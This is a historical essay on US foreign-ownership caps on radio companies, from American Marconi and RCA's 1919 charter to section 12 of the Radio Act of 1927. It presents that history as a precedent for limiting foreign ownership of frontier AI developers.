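# Foreign-ownership caps on radio companies, from the RCA charter to the Communications Act, and their use for frontier AI developers

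## Why governments cared who owned radio stations

A foreign-ownership cap limits the share of a company that foreigners may own or vote. American radio companies have been subject to such caps since 1919, when the founders of the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) wrote into its charter that foreigners could vote no more than a fifth of its stock and that every director had to be a US citizen. Congress put similar limits into the Radio Act of 1927 and then into section 310 of the Communications Act of 1934, where the share limits still stand. These caps are a precedent for the current question of how much foreigners should be able to own of a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models.

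How good a precedent foreign-ownership caps on radio are for frontier AI developers depends on what people feared from foreign-owned stations and how much limiting foreign shareholdings could do about it.

### Cables, radio and the Marconi companies

Before radio, a telegram could cross an ocean only through a submarine cable. Britain had long dominated the cables and, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963), soon wanted its own nationals to control radio as well. Howeth was a retired navy captain and tells the story from the Navy's side, so his account of what the British intended deserves some caution. The American Marconi company's own statements mostly support his account of who owned what.

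Radio mattered to navies because nothing else could reach a ship far from land. *Foreign Ownership Restrictions in Communications and "Cultural" Trade* (BiPaolo, 1996), drawing on a legislative history by the analyst J. Gregory Sidak, traces the American concern to the Japanese navy's use of wireless in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. A board appointed by President Theodore Roosevelt studied the lessons of that war and recommended government control of the young industry, but the Navy could not persuade Congress to accept a government monopoly.

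Diplomats came to rely on radio later. *The Law of Radio Communication* (Davis, 1927) notes that in 1912 almost all radio traffic ran between ships or between ship and shore, and transoceanic service hardly existed. When the cables between the United States and Germany were cut during the First World War, Americans had to use radio for business, diplomacy and news from Germany. Howeth writes that the naval radio system was President Woodrow Wilson's only contact with world affairs during his crossings to and from the Paris Peace Conference in early 1919. On one voyage he spoke to the Secretary of the Navy by radiotelephone from 900 miles off New York. That autumn, *A New and Powerful Wireless Company* (Wireless Age, 1919) claimed that long-distance radio was just as reliable as the cables.

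Most of the commercial radio business belonged to companies that used Guglielmo Marconi's inventions. The parent company was British, and by 1912 its American subsidiary, the Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America (American Marconi), was the only important radio operating company left in the United States. Howeth blames Congress for doing nothing to keep foreign interests out, and unscrupulous stock promoters for the failure of the other companies.

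### Four fears

Foreign control of radio raised four concerns: spying and signals to an enemy, propaganda, dependence on a foreign network in a crisis, and the loss of technology to other countries. Officials tended to speak of these as a single danger, but they call for different remedies, and a limit on foreign shareholding addresses some better than others.

The easiest concern to understand is spying. A telegraph station's operator reads every message that passes through it and can also send messages to a foreign fleet. According to BiPaolo, the original purpose of the American restrictions was to stop foreign agents from transmitting, especially in wartime. Ownership affects this risk because the owner chooses the operators, although a spy can also take a job at a station that citizens own.

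Regular broadcasting to the public began in the United States only in the early 1920s, so in 1919 the worry about propaganda was that a powerful station could send news and official statements across the world in telegraph code. In February 1919 Walter S. Rogers, the communications expert with the American delegation in Paris, gave Wilson a brief on this possibility. Howeth supposes that it reminded Wilson of the psychological effect of his own Fourteen Points, the peace terms that the United States had sent out by radio. Whether or not it did, the American government had used radio in this way itself and had reason to expect that others would.

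The evidence on dependence is more concrete. When the war began, American Marconi had two long-distance stations nearly ready at New Brunswick and Belmar, New Jersey, which were to exchange messages with a matching pair in Britain. The British government took over all the British stations for its own use. That left the New Jersey stations with no counterparts to exchange messages with, as the company's president, John W. Griggs, told shareholders in a circular printed in Wireless Age. According to the magazine Radio Broadcast, the Navy also wanted transoceanic radio in reserve in case submarines cut the cables.

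A wholly American-owned company with the same two New Jersey stations would have received no answer either, because a radio circuit has two ends and the British government controlled one of them. Foreign ownership could instead affect which circuits the company chose, and so whether the United States had other routes when one failed. The evidence for this effect is mixed, since American Marconi already had stations for Japan and was building others for Norway.

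The technology at risk of going abroad was the Alexanderson alternator, a generator developed by the General Electric Company that produced continuous radio waves powerful enough to cross an ocean reliably. Older transmitters used electric sparks, a method the Marconi companies had concluded had no future. In 1915 the British parent company negotiated for exclusive use of the alternator, and gave up only because the war had put British foreign exchange under pressure. After the armistice it offered $3,048,000 for 24 complete transmitters, or $127,000 each, but General Electric preferred to collect royalties. The British company then added $1 million towards development costs, Howeth reports, and the prospect of a British monopoly in world communications alarmed Navy officers.

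A limit on foreign shareholding in radio stations would not have applied to that sale, because General Electric was an American company that wanted to sell an American machine, and the buyer did not need shares in any company to buy it. Controls on exports or on exclusive licenses would address this fear.

### Shares, votes and control

The rest of this history involves a few ideas from company law, which an invented company, Harbor Wireless, can illustrate. It has a New Jersey charter and 1,000 shares, each with one vote. The shareholders elect directors once a year. The directors appoint the president and other officers and decide where to build stations and whose patents to use.

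Control is the power to make those decisions, and it doesn't always match the number of shares owned. Suppose a London firm, Thames Telegraph, owns 300 of Harbor's 1,000 shares and several hundred small investors own the rest. Most small investors ignore the annual meeting. If shareholders cast votes for only 500 shares, including Thames's 300, Thames has a majority and picks the whole board with 30 percent of the stock. If Thames instead owns 450 shares and a single Boston family owns the other 550, the family can outvote Thames every time, even though Thames owns more of Harbor than before.

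Foreign shares are also hard to count. Harbor's register lists the owner of record, who may be a broker or some other nominee. The beneficial owner is whoever receives the share's profits or directs its vote. If Thames holds 300 of Harbor's 1,000 shares, as before, and a New York broker holds another 100 for a client in Paris, the register will show 30 percent of Harbor in foreign hands, although foreigners beneficially own 40 percent.

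Thames can also hold its Harbor shares through another company. It forms a Delaware corporation and transfers its 300 shares to that corporation. If those shares are still enough to choose Harbor's board, the Delaware corporation is Harbor's parent company, and Thames is the Delaware corporation's parent. Every name in Harbor's register is now American, although the same people in London make the decisions.

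### Who owned American Marconi

American Marconi resembled Harbor Wireless in several ways. It was a New Jersey corporation that the British Marconi company had set up as a subsidiary in 1899, according to *Marconi Wireless Telegraph Company of America* on Scripoworld, a share collectors' page. Two officers of the British company sat on its board: Marconi himself, who was also a vice-president, and Godfrey C. Isaacs, the British company's managing director. The president and the general manager were in New York.

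The British company appears to have owned about 18 percent of American Marconi, though neither Griggs nor Howeth gives a percentage. Griggs wrote only of a "substantial" interest. Howeth calls the block that General Electric bought out in 1919 controlling and puts it at 364,826 shares. The 18 percent estimate assumes that American Marconi had two million shares outstanding. That total is inferred from the circular in Wireless Age, in which Griggs proposed that shareholders receive one common share of RCA for each American Marconi share, and American Marconi was to get two million RCA common shares for its assets.

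This estimate is rough and leaves out whatever other foreigners held. If it is right, the holding that so alarmed Washington would by itself have been within the one-fifth that RCA's charter later left open to foreigners.

Part of the explanation is that the British company had ways to control its subsidiary besides owning shares. It had granted American Marconi its patents for the United States and Cuba only, so the American company could not use them to build a network elsewhere. The two companies also expected to operate the Atlantic route together under a traffic agreement, a contract to exchange messages between their stations. Griggs said their plans had always assumed mutual cooperation and control in the transatlantic service. These contracts would have bound American Marconi just as tightly if all its shareholders had been US citizens.

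It also seems that nobody outside the company knew the total foreign share. The United States Shipping Board, a federal agency, awarded American Marconi a contract to maintain the wireless sets on some of its ships, and asked for sworn statements that American citizens owned a majority of the shares. The company could not supply them. Perhaps foreigners owned more than half, in which case investors other than the British parent must have held roughly another third. Or the company may have been unable to swear to the nationality of people whose shares were held in brokers' names. Neither Griggs nor Howeth settles the point. Howeth reports that Edward J. Nally, the general manager, avoided the subject at a government meeting in November 1916 because he did not want to disclose the percentage.

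By 1919 the objection to the company had grown stronger. An article in Radio Broadcast complained of the "practical ownership and direction" of its high-power stations by people who were not US citizens. Griggs told shareholders that the government's opposition was "very strong and irremovable", that many members of Congress shared it, and that the company could not go on with its plans for worldwide service while the British interest remained. Although he had a motive to exaggerate, because he was asking them to approve a sale, the lost affidavits were real.

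### The Radio Act of 1912

All this was lawful under the U.S. Congress's *An Act To regulate radio communication* (1912), usually known as the Radio Act of 1912. Section 1 required anyone sending radio messages between states or to foreign countries to have a station license from the Secretary of Commerce and Labor. Operating without one could bring a fine of up to $500 and the loss of the apparatus. Under section 2, the Secretary could issue licenses only to citizens of the United States or Porto Rico (as the Act spelled it), or to "a company incorporated under the laws of some State or Territory", of the United States, or of Porto Rico.

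A person therefore qualified by citizenship and a company by its place of incorporation. The Act did not limit foreign shareholding or restrict the nationality of directors. A license had to specify who owned the station, but that meant the company, regardless of who owned its shares. Thames Telegraph could not have held a license, but Harbor Wireless could have, even if Thames had owned all 1,000 of its shares. BiPaolo describes the Act as containing foreign ownership restrictions, which is misleading about companies because the restrictions covered only the ownership of stations.

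The gap came to light before the Act took effect, when a New York corporation applied for a license for a transatlantic station at Sayville, on Long Island. The Secretary had reason to believe that German capital controlled the company, and Germany did not let American-owned companies do the same business there. The Attorney General told him in October 1912 that he could not refuse the license. Davis explains that Congress had left the Secretary no discretion so long as the applicant belonged to a class that the Act allowed. The House committee behind the bill had compared the licenses to the papers that the government issued to some 25,000 merchant ships, and had called the system an enumeration of stations. A federal appeals court adopted the Attorney General's reading in February 1923 in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc.*, a dispute about interference between stations (Van Orsdel, 1923).

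So the Act had no ownership test, and the official who issued the licenses had no power to add one. One result was the Sayville station, whose owner from 1914 Judge Mayer described in a later case as an American corporation. When the United States entered the war, the official in charge of enemy property seized the station as German property.

The Act did contain one strong safeguard. Every license had to let the President close the station, or put it under a government department, "in time of war or public peril or disaster", with fair payment to the owner. This applied to citizens and foreigners alike, and the government took over the private stations in 1917. It probably protected against wartime spying and enemy signals better than any limit on foreign shareholding could have. It offered little protection in peacetime, and it could not keep an invention in the country or make a foreign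 government keep the far end of a circuit open.

By late 1916, a committee of government departments had drafted a law to close the gap. It would have limited the percentage of stock that aliens (people who are not US citizens) could own in a radio company and barred them from being officers. Joshua W. Alexander, who chaired the House committee on the merchant marine, introduced the bill, and the hearings in January 1917 included a spirited debate on those provisions. The bill would also have let the government compete with the private companies, and the Secretary of the Navy wanted to go further and buy them out. The break with Germany interrupted the hearings. The committee took the bill up again after the armistice and unanimously tabled it on 16 January 1919, so the limit on alien stock failed with the rest of the bill. Howeth attributes the defeat to hostility to government ownership,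 and Griggs, who had fought the bill, interpreted Congress's decision the same way.

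## Writing the limit into a company charter: RCA, 1919

When the House committee tabled the radio bill in January 1919, the Navy lost its chance of an early law on foreign shareholding. By October, the founders of the new Radio Corporation of America had written a limit on foreign shareholding into its charter. They founded the company after the Navy persuaded General Electric not to sell the Alexanderson alternator to the Marconi companies.

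### The sale that the Navy stopped

In March 1919 Sidney Steadman, the British Marconi company's lawyer, returned to General Electric to negotiate for the alternator. He wanted ten of the 24 machines for the British company and fourteen for American Marconi (Archer, 1938, *History of Radio to 1926*), along with exclusive rights. General Electric badly needed the order because the armistice had ended its war contracts and it would soon have to dismiss skilled workers.

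On 29 March Owen D. Young, a General Electric director, described the negotiations in a letter to Franklin D. Roosevelt, then acting Secretary of the Navy. Young was answering a request to borrow the alternator's inventor, Ernst Alexanderson, for work on the former German station at Sayville. Archer thinks this letter alerted the Navy, whereas Howeth believes the Navy already knew. Commander Stanford C. Hooper of the Navy's engineering bureau wanted to stop the deal. He argued that if the British company got the first machines from the factory, no competitor could catch up, and no American investors would back a new radio company.

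Roosevelt asked General Electric to consult the Navy before reaching a final agreement. As Archer points out, General Electric had no legal duty to comply, since the Navy had no right to interfere with a legitimate sale.

Rear Admiral William H. G. Bullard, who had become Director of Naval Communications on 31 March, took Hooper to New York to make the case in person. Accounts of the meeting dates differ. Young told a Senate committee in 1921 that they met on 5 April, Hooper wrote that it was 7 April, and according to General Electric's records, Bullard met the directors on 8 April. Howeth describes a first meeting in Young's office on the 7th and a larger one the next day, which fits most of this evidence.

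*Economics of the Radio Industry* (Jome, 1925) recounts that the two officers, besides warning of a British monopoly, asked for a wireless version of the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. General Electric's directors shared the aim but had practical objections. They had spent more than $1 million on the machine, the Marconi companies were the only large customers for it, and they had a duty to their shareholders. They also warned that refusing to sell might achieve nothing, because General Electric did not control a competing transmitter, the Poulsen arc. But a naval officer quoted by Archer recalled that the government had already bought the arc patents to keep them from British Marconi, which weakens that last objection.

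Bullard also told Young in private that President Wilson was concerned about British domination of wireless. Ten years later Wilson's physician, Cary Grayson, testified that the President had spoken in Paris of sending Young a message about American rights in radio. But Bullard had not mentioned such an instruction to Hooper, and Archer suspects that Bullard presented a conversation as an order. Whatever Wilson had said, the directors voted to break off the Marconi negotiations.

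### The plan for a government charter

General Electric now had an expensive machine and nobody to sell it to. The Navy officers suggested that GE create its own customer by setting up an American communications company. Young agreed that this might work, but only if the government chartered the company and gave it a monopoly.

A naval officer and Albert G. Davis, the head of General Electric's patent department, drafted the terms. Under their plan, the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly on low-frequency radio in the United States, the government and General Electric would license patents to each other, and a senior naval officer would sit in on board meetings. The monopoly would have depended on an act of Congress.

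Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, considered the draft when he returned from Europe around the end of May. He thought the plan had merit but disliked monopolies, and he still hoped Congress would agree to government ownership of radio. Archer writes that Daniels intended to ask Congress once more and, if that failed, to accept Young's company as a necessary evil. He also sent Young to consult Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who supported the plan.

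General Electric decided not to wait, and Young told Daniels that it would form the company privately. He promised that the by-laws would include a permanent guarantee of American control and a board seat for a Navy representative. The limit on foreign ownership was therefore a voluntary commitment to a Cabinet officer who had promised nothing in return.

### Pressure without a law

The new company also needed stations and people who knew how to run them, and American Marconi had both. On 12 May Young suggested to Nally, American Marconi's general manager, that the two companies join forces. Nally had already concluded that somebody would have to buy out the British shareholder.

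The government had for some time been putting American Marconi at a disadvantage over its foreign ownership. In 1915 the State Department twice refused to help the company win permission to operate in South America, because of its foreign affiliation. Around the start of the war, Nally asked Hooper why competitors got government orders and his company did not. Hooper told him to put the company's stock and control into American hands and to stop offering the Navy equipment that did not meet its specifications. The Shipping Board's demand for affidavits of majority American ownership put another contract at risk. RCA later took over that contract, which covered the radio equipment on 400 ships.

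None of this required new legislation, because a government can choose its suppliers and decide which companies its diplomats will help. The Navy was also still operating American Marconi's stations under its wartime powers, and private owners did not get such stations back until 1 March 1920.

Nally and Davis sailed for England in June to buy the British company's shares. They had a strong bargaining position even though Congress had passed no limit. According to Howeth, the British directors thought Congress might yet legislate against foreign control of American stations, which could make their shares hard to keep. After about two months of talks, the directors reluctantly sold General Electric 364,826 shares on 5 September.

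That is probably the date of the agreement, with delivery to follow. Griggs's circular of 22 October to American Marconi's shareholders, printed in Wireless Age, describes the British company as still holding its shares. General Electric was to acquire them if the plan went through, and American Marconi's shareholders were not due to vote until 20 November.

Griggs did not state the price, but his figures suggest it was $5 a share. General Electric had set aside $2.5 million, part of it for the British shares and the rest for RCA. In return for its contribution to RCA, it received 135,174 preferred shares with a face value of $5 each, or $675,870. Subtracting that leaves $1,824,130, which is exactly $5 for each of the 364,826 British shares. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, and it supports Howeth's figure for the number of British shares.

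RCA was incorporated in Delaware on 17 October 1919, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Chain Broadcasting* (1941). It signed its main agreement with American Marconi on 20 November and took over nearly all of that company's property. Young became chairman and Nally president. Howeth reports that the only change for the staff was the company name on their pay checks.

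The agreement also protected the sellers against Daniels's policy. According to Jome, if the government took over RCA outside war or a national emergency, ownership of the transferred property would return to American Marconi. The government had obtained an American-owned company, but nationalizing it in peacetime would be awkward.

### The three charter articles

Howeth summarizes three articles of RCA's charter, drawing on a 1923 Federal Trade Commission report, and Jome prints the wording of two of them. The first of these allowed a person to become a director or officer only if they were "at the time of such election a citizen of the United States". This would have excluded Marconi and Isaacs, who had sat on American Marconi's board.

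The citizenship rule excluded foreigners but not the American managers who had worked with them, and it could not change how those managers thought the business should work. Hooper himself had suggested that the new company keep American Marconi's staff. Other Navy officers later objected that former Marconi managers held senior posts at RCA and still thought that only the Marconi companies and their successors had legal rights in radio.

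The article on shares let RCA's board issue foreign share certificates, marked as such on their face, for up to 20 percent of the company's shares. Foreigners could own and vote these shares "without restriction", with the same rights as other shareholders. The quoted phrase implies that foreigners could not freely vote shares with ordinary certificates, and Griggs likewise described the special certificates as covering the shares that foreigners could vote.

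The marking made the limit easier to administer, because RCA could count the marked certificates it had issued to find out how many votes foreigners were entitled to cast, instead of investigating every shareholder. For ordinary shares it still had to rely on the register, which would not list foreigners who held them through brokers.

The 20 percent limit applied to shares "at the time outstanding", meaning those already issued, and the total included the foreign shares. The board could therefore issue one foreign share for every four ordinary ones. If 4 million ordinary shares were outstanding, for example, foreigners could have 1 million, a fifth of the combined 5 million.

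As with Harbor Wireless, low turnout could let a minority of shareholders take control. Foreigners who voted a full fifth of the shares would have a majority of the votes cast if turnout fell below 40 percent, although they could still elect only US citizens.

The remaining article allowed the US government to take part in running the company, but only to the extent the directors thought advisable, so the government had no right to insist on a role.

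### How many foreign shares the limit allowed

RCA had preferred and common stock. Preferred shares paid a fixed dividend before common shares received anything, but both kinds carried one vote per share. The circular of October 1919 gives the number of shares the founders planned to issue.

| Recipient | Preferred shares | Common shares | Total votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General Electric | 135,174 | 2,000,000 | 2,135,174 |
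| American Marconi, for its shareholders | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Total | 2,135,174 | 4,000,000 | 6,135,174 |

Under the initial plan, foreigners could have held at most 1,227,034 shares with special certificates (a fifth of 6,135,174, rounded down). The ceiling would rise as RCA issued more stock, and RCA was already due to give General Electric further preferred shares in payment for alternators.

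American Marconi's shareholders were to receive one preferred and one common RCA share for each share they held. Foreign shareholders needed special certificates to keep their votes. Griggs said that American Marconi and General Electric would try to obtain enough certificates for "all or substantially all" of them.

Whether there were enough special certificates depends on how many American Marconi shares foreigners owned, which is unclear. Each old share became two voting shares in RCA, so the limit allowed certificates for 613,517 old shares. Suppose the company could not supply the Shipping Board's affidavits because foreigners owned more than half of its roughly 2 million shares. After General Electric bought the British company's 364,826 shares, other foreigners would still have owned at least 635,174. They would have needed certificates for at least 1,270,348 RCA shares, which is at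 least 43,000 more than the limit allowed. On that assumption, "substantially all" accurately described what Griggs could offer.

If foreigners owned much less than a fifth, the cap would have left plenty of room. Hooper wrote in Radio Broadcast that the British held most of American Marconi's stock, while Archer says the company had always been largely American-owned. Neither gives a count. Howeth and Jome don't explain why the founders set the cap at a fifth. The founders may have picked a figure to accommodate most of the existing foreign shareholders, but this is a guess based on how close the numbers are.

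The British company's own holding is a clearer example of what the limit could do. It was estimated at about 18 percent of American Marconi's 2 million shares. The terms for the preferred stock support that estimate, since shareholders were to exchange their $5 shares at face value for $10 million of RCA preferred stock, which implies 2 million shares. The holding would have exceeded a fifth only if American Marconi had fewer than 1,824,130 shares outstanding.

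If American Marconi had adopted a one-fifth limit, the British company could have kept all its shares. Other foreigners could then have voted only about 35,000 shares before the foreign total reached a fifth, so the limit might have taken votes from small investors in Paris but none from the British company. In RCA, the same British holding would have become 729,652 shares, just under 12 percent of the planned total.

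General Electric's purchase removed the British company as a shareholder. Griggs told shareholders that the government's support depended on eliminating any holding by a foreign *wireless company*. That requirement differs from a limit on total foreign ownership because it depends on who the shareholder is and what other business it has. The article Jome quotes contains no such requirement, and its wording would have let British Marconi buy foreign share certificates later, up to the full 20 percent.

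### The Navy's representative

In January 1920 RCA's board used the article on government participation. It invited President Wilson to nominate a naval officer, ranked captain or higher, to present the government's views at meetings of shareholders and directors. The Navy chose Bullard, and Wilson approved him on 14 January.

Bullard could listen, object and tell the Navy what RCA was planning. Howeth mentions no power to vote or to veto a decision. Young had promised Daniels a Navy member of the board, but the Navy seems to have got something more like an observer. RCA's *Annual Report of the Directors* (1923) does not list Bullard among the 14 directors.

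According to Howeth, Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings between 14 January 1920 and 28 July 1931, but the second date must be wrong, since Howeth also says that Bullard was dead by 1929. The year may be a misprint for 1921. If the attendance figures come from the October 1923 article by Bullard that Howeth goes on to quote, the period ended before the article was published.

Attendance gave the Navy little influence over RCA's commercial policy. In 1920 RCA gained a monopoly on sales of the three-element vacuum tube, which made radio receivers far more sensitive. The Navy had encouraged the patent agreements behind this monopoly because it wanted ships to be able to buy tubes. But RCA refused to sell them to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or maintenance service. Hooper protested to Young in December 1920, and the Navy's engineering bureau complained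 again the following April. RCA did not relax the policy until April 1922, and then only with restrictions.

Young also agreed to get the government's approval before Westinghouse became a major RCA shareholder, but he had not done so when Westinghouse joined in June 1921. That December he told the Secretary of the Navy that he did not know which department had authority to act for the government on radio, although the Navy had been sending an officer to his board meetings.

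### What a charter could and could not do

A charter limit was quicker to adopt than a law. RCA had its limit about six months after Bullard and Hooper first met Young, while the proposed law had made no progress since the hearings of January 1917. The founders could also tailor the charter to the company. They could write rules for its directors, accommodate existing foreign investors and invite a naval officer to meetings without devising a system for every radio station in the country.

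Jome explains that RCA acquired all the privately owned American stations powerful enough for transoceanic service. This helped make the charter limit effective, because at the end of 1919 a rule for RCA covered, in practice, the whole private American transoceanic business.

Under Delaware company law, the shareholders could vote to remove the limit from RCA's charter if the board proposed it. Foreigners could not have done this with a fifth of the votes, but General Electric was close to a majority. Its original RCA shares and those due in exchange for the British holding would have given it 2,864,826 votes, or about 47 percent. If every shareholder voted, it would have needed another 202,762 for a majority.

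In 1919 General Electric had good reasons to keep the limit, since it had just promised Daniels a permanent guarantee of American control. But a few months earlier it had been ready to give British Marconi exclusive rights to the alternator, when that was the best business available. Shareholders can also change, as when the American Telephone and Telegraph Company bought a million RCA shares in July 1920 and sold them all by January 1923. The government had no vote on the charter and no contract that required RCA to keep the limit. It could apply commercial and diplomatic pressure again, but the 1912 Act would not have let it refuse RCA a station license for breaching the charter.

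The charter also did not stop foreigners from obtaining the alternator. In its report for 1922, RCA told shareholders that it had contracted to supply plans for a Swedish government station with two of the machines. This was less serious than the exclusive sale that had alarmed the Navy, because RCA kept its own rights and could go on using the technology. Still, it shows that the limit on shares left export decisions to the company.

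The most obvious gap was that RCA's charter applied only to RCA. A foreign company could still set up an American subsidiary and apply for a station license, as the German owners behind Sayville had done. Young complained in a December 1921 letter that Congress had passed no law to keep foreign interests from establishing stations in the United States. He had a commercial motive, because he argued in the same letter that RCA should have a monopoly of American international radio. The Secretary of the Navy rejected the monopoly but agreed about the gap. He said it was "essential" to prevent foreigners from getting licenses to build stations in the country.

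## Making the limit a condition of every license: the Radio Act of 1927

RCA's charter bound only RCA, and RCA's shareholders could change it. The *United States Radio Act of 1927* avoided both weaknesses by making a limit on foreign votes a condition of every station license. Transmitting required a license, so a company over the limit could not lawfully run a station, whatever its charter allowed.

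The Act replaced the 1912 law and created a Federal Radio Commission to issue licenses for the first year. After that, the Secretary of Commerce was to handle undisputed applications. A license lasted at most three years for a broadcaster and five for any other station, so a company would have to qualify again at each renewal.

The 1912 Act required officials to license every applicant in a permitted class. The 1927 Act gave them wide discretion by allowing them to grant a license only if it would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". But Section 12 listed applicants to whom a license "shall not be granted", so officials could not make an exception for a foreign-owned station, however useful it might be.

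### Who could not hold a license

The first clause of Section 12 barred aliens and "the representative of any alien" from holding licenses. The 1912 Act already required individual licensees to be citizens, so the main change was adding representatives. This covered front men, such as an American who applied for a license on behalf of Thames Telegraph, the London firm in the Harbor Wireless example. Congress did not define "representative", so officials had to decide how close the connection had to be.

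Foreign governments, their representatives and companies organized under foreign law were also ineligible, as they had been in effect under the 1912 Act.

The final clause closed the gap that the German-owned station at Sayville had exposed. It made an American company ineligible if any of its officers or directors was an alien, or if foreigners could vote more than one-fifth of its capital stock. American Marconi would have been ineligible because Marconi and Isaacs sat on its board, even though the British company's estimated 18 percent of the shares was under the limit.

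A company still qualified if foreigners could vote exactly one-fifth of its stock, so they could vote 200 of Harbor's 1,000 shares, but not 201. The limit applied to all foreign votes together, whether or not the shareholders cooperated. Ten unconnected investors from ten foreign countries, with 3 percent each, would have put Harbor over the limit.

The same rules applied when a license changed hands "either voluntarily or involuntarily", so a foreign bank that foreclosed on a bankrupt station could not take over its license. Even a transfer between two citizens needed the licensing authority's written consent.

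Congress applied section 12 to almost every private transmitter, from RCA's transoceanic stations to amateur sets. Foreign ships in American waters did not need a license, and government stations had separate rules.

### Counting votes instead of ownership

Congress limited the stock that "may be voted" by foreigners, which can be very different from the stock they own. Suppose Harbor issues another 1,000 shares that carry no votes and sells them all to investors in London. Foreigners now own half the company, but Harbor can keep its license because they cannot vote those shares.

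The non-voting shares could even raise the share of votes open to foreigners, because section 12 set the limit at a fifth of the capital stock and did not mention voting stock separately. Harbor now has 2,000 shares, and a fifth of them is 400. Read literally, the rule would let foreigners vote 400 of the 1,000 voting shares, or 40 percent of the votes. Officials might have rejected that reading, but Congress could have prevented the problem by setting the limit at a fifth of the votes.

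In other cases, counting votes was stricter than counting ownership. Suppose US citizens own all of Harbor's original 1,000 shares, but a Boston family has let Thames Telegraph vote the family's 300 shares in return for a loan. Harbor would meet a limit on foreign ownership, since foreigners own none of its shares, but section 12 would make it ineligible for a license because a foreign company could vote 30 percent of its stock.

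The mention of representatives also affected which shares counted as foreign. The New York broker who held 100 Harbor shares for a client in Paris would arguably be the client's representative if he voted them as the client instructed, so those shares would count as foreign.

The words "may be" meant that a foreigner's right to vote was enough, so officials did not have to wait for an annual meeting to see who attended.

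Section 12 did not limit influence through patents, loans or traffic agreements, which had tied American Marconi to its British parent. Congress also wrote no separate rule for parent companies, so Thames might still have controlled Harbor through a Delaware corporation.

### Sworn statements and revocation

During the war, American Marconi had been unable to swear that citizens owned most of its stock. Section 10 of the Radio Act let officials demand sworn information from every applicant, including about citizenship and who owned the proposed station. They could ask for further written statements at any time while the license ran.

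Congress did not itself require a list of shareholders. Officials' regulations and forms determined whether a company had to investigate the people behind its registered shares.

Applicants also had to say who owned any stations they planned to communicate with and where those stations were. This was relevant to the fear of dependence on foreign networks because officials could learn that an American company's only partner abroad belonged to a foreign government. Section 12 did not, however, make that a reason to refuse the license.

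Under section 14, the commission could revoke a license for a false statement, for breaking the Act's restrictions, or because of new information that would have justified refusing the license. A company that met the limit when it applied could therefore lose its license if foreigners later gained too many votes. Knowingly swearing a false oath could bring a fine of up to $5,000, five years in prison, or both.

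Revocation was slow. The commission had to give 30 days' notice, and a licensee that asked for a hearing in that time could keep operating until the hearing ended. The licensee could then appeal to a court. The Act set no grace period for reducing foreign votes, but these delays might have provided one in practice.

A company whose shares trade on an exchange cannot choose who buys them, so sales it had no part in could put its license at risk. A charter like RCA's offered some protection. If foreigners could vote only with specially marked certificates, and the company issued few enough of them, ordinary trading could not take it over the limit.

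Section 10 gave officials a more flexible power over stations that carried commercial messages to and from foreign countries. They could impose on these stations any terms, conditions or restrictions that section 2 of a 1921 law allowed for submarine-cable licenses. RCA's transoceanic stations therefore had to meet the fixed limit in section 12, and officials could also add conditions written for a particular license.

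### Did Congress copy RCA?

*Regulating a New Medium*, a Macmillan textbook chapter, describes RCA's 20 percent limit as a government restriction that "became law in 1927". Calling it a government restriction is wrong, because the limit was a provision in a private company's charter. The claim that it became law in 1927 is plausible, because the Radio Act's rules were similar to the charter's.

| | RCA charter, 1919 | Radio Act, 1927 |
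|---|---|---|
| Directors and officers | Each had to be "at the time of such election a citizen of the United States" | No officer or director could be an alien |
| Limit on foreign votes | Special certificates for up to 20 percent of outstanding shares | No more than "one-fifth of the capital stock" |
| What to count | Marked certificates | Stock that "may be voted" by aliens or their representatives |
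| Government's remedy | None | Refusal or revocation of the license |

RCA could issue foreign share certificates for up to a fifth of its stock, and the Act excluded only companies in which foreigners could vote more than a fifth of the stock. If Congress had excluded companies with "one-fifth or more", RCA could not have used its full allowance. Both rules also focused on votes. These similarities suggest that the Act's drafters knew about RCA's arrangement, or at least did not want to disturb it.

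The wording is less similar. The charter required directors to be US citizens when elected, whereas the Act's requirement applied throughout the license. If a director had given up US citizenship halfway through a term, RCA would not have breached the charter article but could have lost its licenses. The two texts share no distinctive phrase, although a statute covering every station could hardly have repeated a clause about one company's share certificates.

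The Alexander bill of January 1917, which also limited alien stock, is an earlier possible source. Howeth does not give the bill's percentage. If it was one-fifth, RCA's founders may have taken their number from the bill, and Congress may have returned to its own earlier draft.

The Navy had an interest in both the bill and the charter. According to Marconi Service News (1917), a magazine for Marconi employees, Daniels endorsed the bill's provisions on station ownership and licensing in December 1916. In July 1919, after hearing Young's promise of permanent American control of RCA, he asked Congress for a Navy monopoly of ship-to-shore and international radio. The monopoly would have made a limit on private foreign shareholders largely unnecessary, but Congress did not act on the request.

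Zajácz concludes from archival research in *Liberating American Communications* that the Radio Act's foreign ownership rules were part of the Navy's strategy to end British supremacy in international communications. In her account, the rules targeted wireless telegraphy as a weapon of war, although people now associate them mainly with broadcasting. If she is right, the RCA charter and the Act could be similar because the Navy wanted the same thing from both.

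### From the 1922 conference to the Act

The next bills came out of a conference on radio telephony that Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, called in February 1922, as broadcasting was growing quickly. Radio Service Bulletin's *Report of Department of Commerce Conference on Radio Telephony* (1922) lists a Navy captain, Samuel W. Bryant, and Representative Wallace H. White of Maine among the members, but no representative of RCA. The conference's general resolutions covered the Secretary's power over stations, regulation in the public interest and access to equipment that reduced interference, but did not mention foreign ownership.

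In June 1922, Senator Frank Kellogg and White introduced matching bills to amend the 1912 Act. The introduction to a letter in the magazine Radio Age credited Hoover's committee with the draft. *twenty two in 22*, a history by an amateur radio operator with the call sign W2PA, reports that section 2 of the bill barred licenses for foreign interests, but the history does not mention a limit on shares. The House held a hearing on 2 January 1923. Supporters could not resolve the opposition in the Senate before Congress recessed a few weeks later, and the bill died.

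Time credited White and Senator Clarence Dill with writing the 1927 bill, and reported that the Senate twice refused to delay it by sending it back to conference. White is therefore a personal link to the final law, but a shared author does not show where the one-fifth limit came from.

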